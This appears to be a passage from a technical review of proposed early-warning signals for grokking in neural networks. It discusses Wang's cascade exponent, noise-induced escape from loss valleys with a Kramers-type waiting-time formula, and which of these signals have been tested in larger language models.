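Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, measured how far a disturbance in one part of the gradient spreads to the rest. Wang adapted the method from a model of earthquakes. It places the entries of the gradient at one moment on an artificial network of links. Each of the largest tenth of the entries passes 30 percent of its value to its neighbours, which may pass on some of theirs, and the program counts the updates in the resulting cascade. Wang repeated this for models with different numbers of weights N and found the exponent D for which the largest cascade grows as N^D, where random gradients give D = 1.

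For addition modulo 59, D averaged 1.12 before generalisation and 0.92 after it, crossing 1 at the jump. The crossing wasn't visible on an ordinary time axis. It appeared only when time was measured relative to the moment each run generalised, which no developer knows in advance. D also compares models of several sizes, so a developer with a single model can't calculate it.

Wang's only evidence of an advance warning is that D differed between models that generalised and models that did not about 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) before generalisation. At epoch 100 the values were about 1.02 and 1.75 respectively. The comparison is hard to interpret because the two groups contained different mixtures of model sizes. Generalisation also came as early as epoch 29 in some of Wang's models and as late as epoch 3,000 in others, so some of the models that generalised may already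 have done so by epoch 100.

A companion paper, Wang (2026), *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, covers networks of 81 to 2,001 weights that learned XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 in these networks instead of falling, so an observer would not know whether to watch for a rise or a fall. The networks were trained and tested on the same four input patterns, the only ones XOR has, so this sudden learning is not generalisation to unseen examples. The unevenness of the weights' sizes peaked within ten epochs of the jump, so it marks the event but does not warn of it.

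Small language models give the same kind of evidence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a network with 3.6 million weights that learned to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time. Its word statistics all jumped at the same point in training, when its output changed from fragments to words, but the loss curves showed nothing unusual.

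Variance also rises when a model suddenly learns a problem in reinforcement learning. The variance of its pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), as in a flickering lake, but here p is the accuracy, so the variance adds no information to the accuracy itself. For example, a rise in accuracy from 1 to 5 percent increases the variance almost fivefold.

*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* reports an experiment that comes closer to the theory of critical slowing down, because it disturbed a model and then let it recover. The researchers interrupted the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion weights and briefly trained it to copy its own correct solutions. Its reward dropped sharply, then returned to about its previous level once reinforcement learning resumed. The researchers wanted to find out when the interruption does more good than harm, and did not compare recovery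 rates. Repeating the interruption every few dozen steps on copies of the model would show whether recovery slows before the model learns a group of new problems.

### Grokking as a chance escape

These searches assume that something measurable builds up before the jump. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the jump needs no such buildup. In their account, the network sits in one valley of the loss, and a barrier separates it from a better solution in another. Random batches keep pushing the weights around until a run of pushes happens to carry them over the barrier.

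This is noise-induced tipping, and the expected wait depends exponentially on the barrier, as in Kramers' formula. The strength of the noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so

ln(waiting time) = constant + C × batch size / learning rate

where C depends on the height of the barrier. If the last term is 3 at one learning rate, halving the rate makes it 6, and the wait becomes about 20 times as long.

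Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on a network with 170 weights in three layers and two patterns to learn. A penalty on large weights creates a fold, as in the three-weight network with weight decay. Above a certain penalty, the state in which the network has learned both patterns disappears. They first trained the network with a penalty just above that threshold, so that it learned only one pattern, then lowered the penalty and continued training. The network remained stuck for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the second pattern. Starting from random weights with the lower penalty, it learned both in about 10 epochs.

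They then measured the average wait at five learning rates, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the wait was nearly linear in the ratio of batch size to learning rate, which explained 99.1 percent of the variation. They kept the batch size at 64 throughout, so these runs don't test the effect of changing it. A simple check would be to double both the batch size and the learning rate, which should leave the wait unchanged if only the ratio matters.

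If this account is right, classical slowing need not appear before grokking, just as it need not appear before other noise-induced jumps out of a valley that keeps its shape. A developer could estimate the chance of generalisation at each step, but not predict when it would happen. The account would also explain why generalisation came earlier when Xu added noise.

The idea that a network stays trapped until it escapes by chance fits ordinary grokking less well than it fits the experiment designed for it. The researchers deliberately put the network in the trap, and a network that started from random weights was never trapped. If escape depended on chance, a network should also sometimes escape early. In the five repeat runs by Truong and colleagues, the network took 14,260 steps to generalise on average and 9,200 in the fastest run. If the chance of escape were the same at every step, all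 five runs would take at least 9,200 steps only about 4 percent of the time. The spectral entropy also fell steadily through the plateau, so the network was changing during that time.

The effect of the learning rate is another difficulty for the rare-event explanation. Xu's SCAN networks took 6,900 steps on average at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 18,500 at half that rate. If the logarithm of the wait rose linearly with one over the learning rate, as the formula predicts, a rate of 0.00001 would need about 50 million steps. The one run at that rate took 115,000. This doesn't cleanly refute the formula, because it describes plain training on random batches and Xu used a relative of Adam, which rescales its steps. But steady progress at a speed set by the learning rate describes those runs better than a long wait for a rare event.

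Researchers disagree about whether a barrier exists at all. Ersoy and Wiesner cite work by Zhang and colleagues that found no entropy barrier and compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. Both ideas could be partly right, since steady change could bring the network close to generalising and noise could then determine the exact step. A signal could then show that generalisation had become likely, but its timing would still be very uncertain, as with the lake that noise tips shortly before its fold.

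### What has been tested at scale

None of these papers shows a signal from fluctuations, recovery or curvature ahead of sudden generalisation in a large production run. Xu's largest network had 1.5 million weights, and Xu says the defect is untested in language models with billions. Wang's largest had about 115,000. Truong and colleagues worked with one-layer transformers and list a test on the Pythia language models as a next step. The 1.5-billion-weight model was far larger, but its accuracy gave no advance signal.

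Grokking may also occur in larger models. Truong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that reports similar delayed changes while language models train on large collections of text, with the timing varying across the data. This variation makes a single number for the whole network harder to use. If one skill out of thousands is about to appear, its effect on the defect could be too small to see.

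The extra computation is a smaller obstacle. Each measurement of Xu's defect takes four passes through the network for each of five pairs of batches, or 20 in all. Measuring it every 500 steps with batches of the usual size would add about 4 percent to the computation used in training.

Researchers could begin without a new training run, because calculating the defect requires only a saved copy of a model and some training data. Baherwani and colleagues have already found when their Pythia models learned to continue a repeated list, and which smaller models never did. Calculating the defect for every saved copy of these models would show how often it rises before the skill appears, and how often it rises in models that never learn the skill.
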